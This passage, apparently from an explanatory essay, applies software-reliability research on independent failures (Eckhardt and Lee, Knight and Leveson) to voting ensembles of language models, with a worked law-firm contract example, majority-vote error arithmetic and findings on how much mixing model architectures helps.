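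Part of the shortfall would appear with any set of models, because the researchers' independence estimate treats all tests as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs fall short of such an estimate whenever some tests are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce this problem, and found that the models' failures overlapped more on those cases.

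They also examined about 650 partly correct solutions by hand. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but their reasoning was less varied than that suggests. Most made the same mistake of looking only at overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

The benefit came from mixing models, and it is hard to say how much came from mixing architectures. Nogueira and colleagues included both dense and MoE models and say that failures were correlated regardless of architecture. But they didn't compare pairs with the same architecture to pairs with different ones, and none of the open models they used is a hybrid or a diffusion model. The most complementary pair was GPT-OSS, an MoE model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is probably one too, so their failures may differ more because of training than architecture.

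### Which inputs are hard for which architecture

The theory carries over to language models if $\theta_A(x)$ stands for the share of training runs of architecture A that get input $x$ wrong. Two runs of A then fail together at a rate of $\mathrm{E}[\theta_A^2]$, and one run each of A and B at $\mathrm{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]$. If all the runs use the same data, the difference shows what architecture contributes:

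$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[\theta_A^2]+\mathrm{E}[\theta_B^2]}{2} - \mathrm{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the two same-architecture pairs do on average. The right-hand side is zero when each input is equally hard for both architectures, however much their layers differ. A mixed pair may still do no better than two copies of the better architecture.

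Suppose the law firm has 1,000 contracts, and a model has an even chance of error on any contract that is hard for it and never errs on the others. Forty contracts have unusual terms, which are hard for every model because they all learned the usual terms. Another 40 are hard only for a purely recurrent model, because they depend on a detail from an early page that it may have lost from its fixed-size state but a transformer can look up. In one scenario, these are the only hard contracts. In a second, 40 more, with long chains of amendments, are hard only for the transformer. In both scenarios, the recurrent model errs on an average of 40 contracts, half of the 80 that are hard for it.

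| Pair | Both wrong, transformer has no weakness of its own | Both wrong, transformer has its own 40 hard contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Two recurrent models | 20 | 20 |
| Two transformers | 10 | 20 |
| One of each | 10 | 10 |

In the first scenario, two transformers would work as well for the firm as the mixed pair. A second architecture helps only if it gets right some inputs that are hard for the first. That happens only in the second scenario, where each model is right on some inputs that are hard for the other. Even there, the 10 remaining joint errors all come from the unusual terms, and changing the layers would not remove them.

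In a majority vote among three models, outvoting the errors particular to each architecture takes three architectures with different weaknesses. If two of the models are recurrent, they can both get details from early in the input wrong and outvote the transformer.

Variety works best when it targets a known source of failure. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite 30 C functions in different ways and kept only the 234 rewrites that a formal checker proved equivalent to the originals. The variants protect against bugs in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, because such a bug is unlikely to affect all of them. They don't protect against errors in the original function, because every variant reproduces those errors.

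### What the models share

Models reviewing the same contract share an input, as programmers working from the same specification do. If a clause is ambiguous, the ambiguity reaches every model. Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected their specification and believed that it caused none of the common faults, but the students still misunderstood the same geometry.

Shared training data may be a larger problem for language models than shared textbooks were for the students. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, but language models are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

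### The cost of a weaker member

A different architecture is worth less if it is also less accurate. Suppose a firm's best model errs on 2% of questions and it adds two others that each err on a share $q$, with all errors independent. The majority is wrong with probability

$$2(0.02)\,q(1-q) + q^2$$

With $q = 10\%$, the majority vote errs 1.36% of the time, compared with 2% for the best model alone. The vote's error rate reaches 2% at $q = 12.5\%$ and 2.76% at $q = 15\%$. So even partners with independent errors make the result worse if they err more than about six times as often as the best model, and the limit is lower if their errors overlap.

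Nogueira and colleagues found this effect in their data. Votes among solutions from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, the strongest pair, were correct 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS alone was correct 98%. Five-way votes that combined two of the weaker models, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did worse than their members' average. The researchers recommend testing the best single model before paying for several.

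### Where the analogy with software breaks

An ordinary program that fails on an input will fail on it again whenever the same circumstances recur, as Littlewood and colleagues explain. A language model may answer the same question differently on a second run, so a firm can get some variation from a single model.

Voting also requires outputs that a computer can compare. The 1986 programs returned 241 true-or-false values, which are much easier to compare than contract summaries.

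Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only when the faulty versions agree, and that Knight and Leveson shouldn't have counted other joint failures. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no output has failed too. That is right for a program that must keep working in flight, but the law firm can pass a disagreement to a lawyer, so for the firm two different wrong answers are almost as good as a right one.

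Failure rates also differ greatly. Two models that each err on 10% of contracts can fail together at most 10 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, whereas two programs that each fail on 0.07% of inputs can fail together more than 1,000 times as often.

Language models err more often than life-critical software, which makes it easier to test whether their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, because testers would never see enough failures to check it. A language model that errs on 10% of contracts makes about 100 errors in 1,000, so testers can count how many of them a second model repeats.
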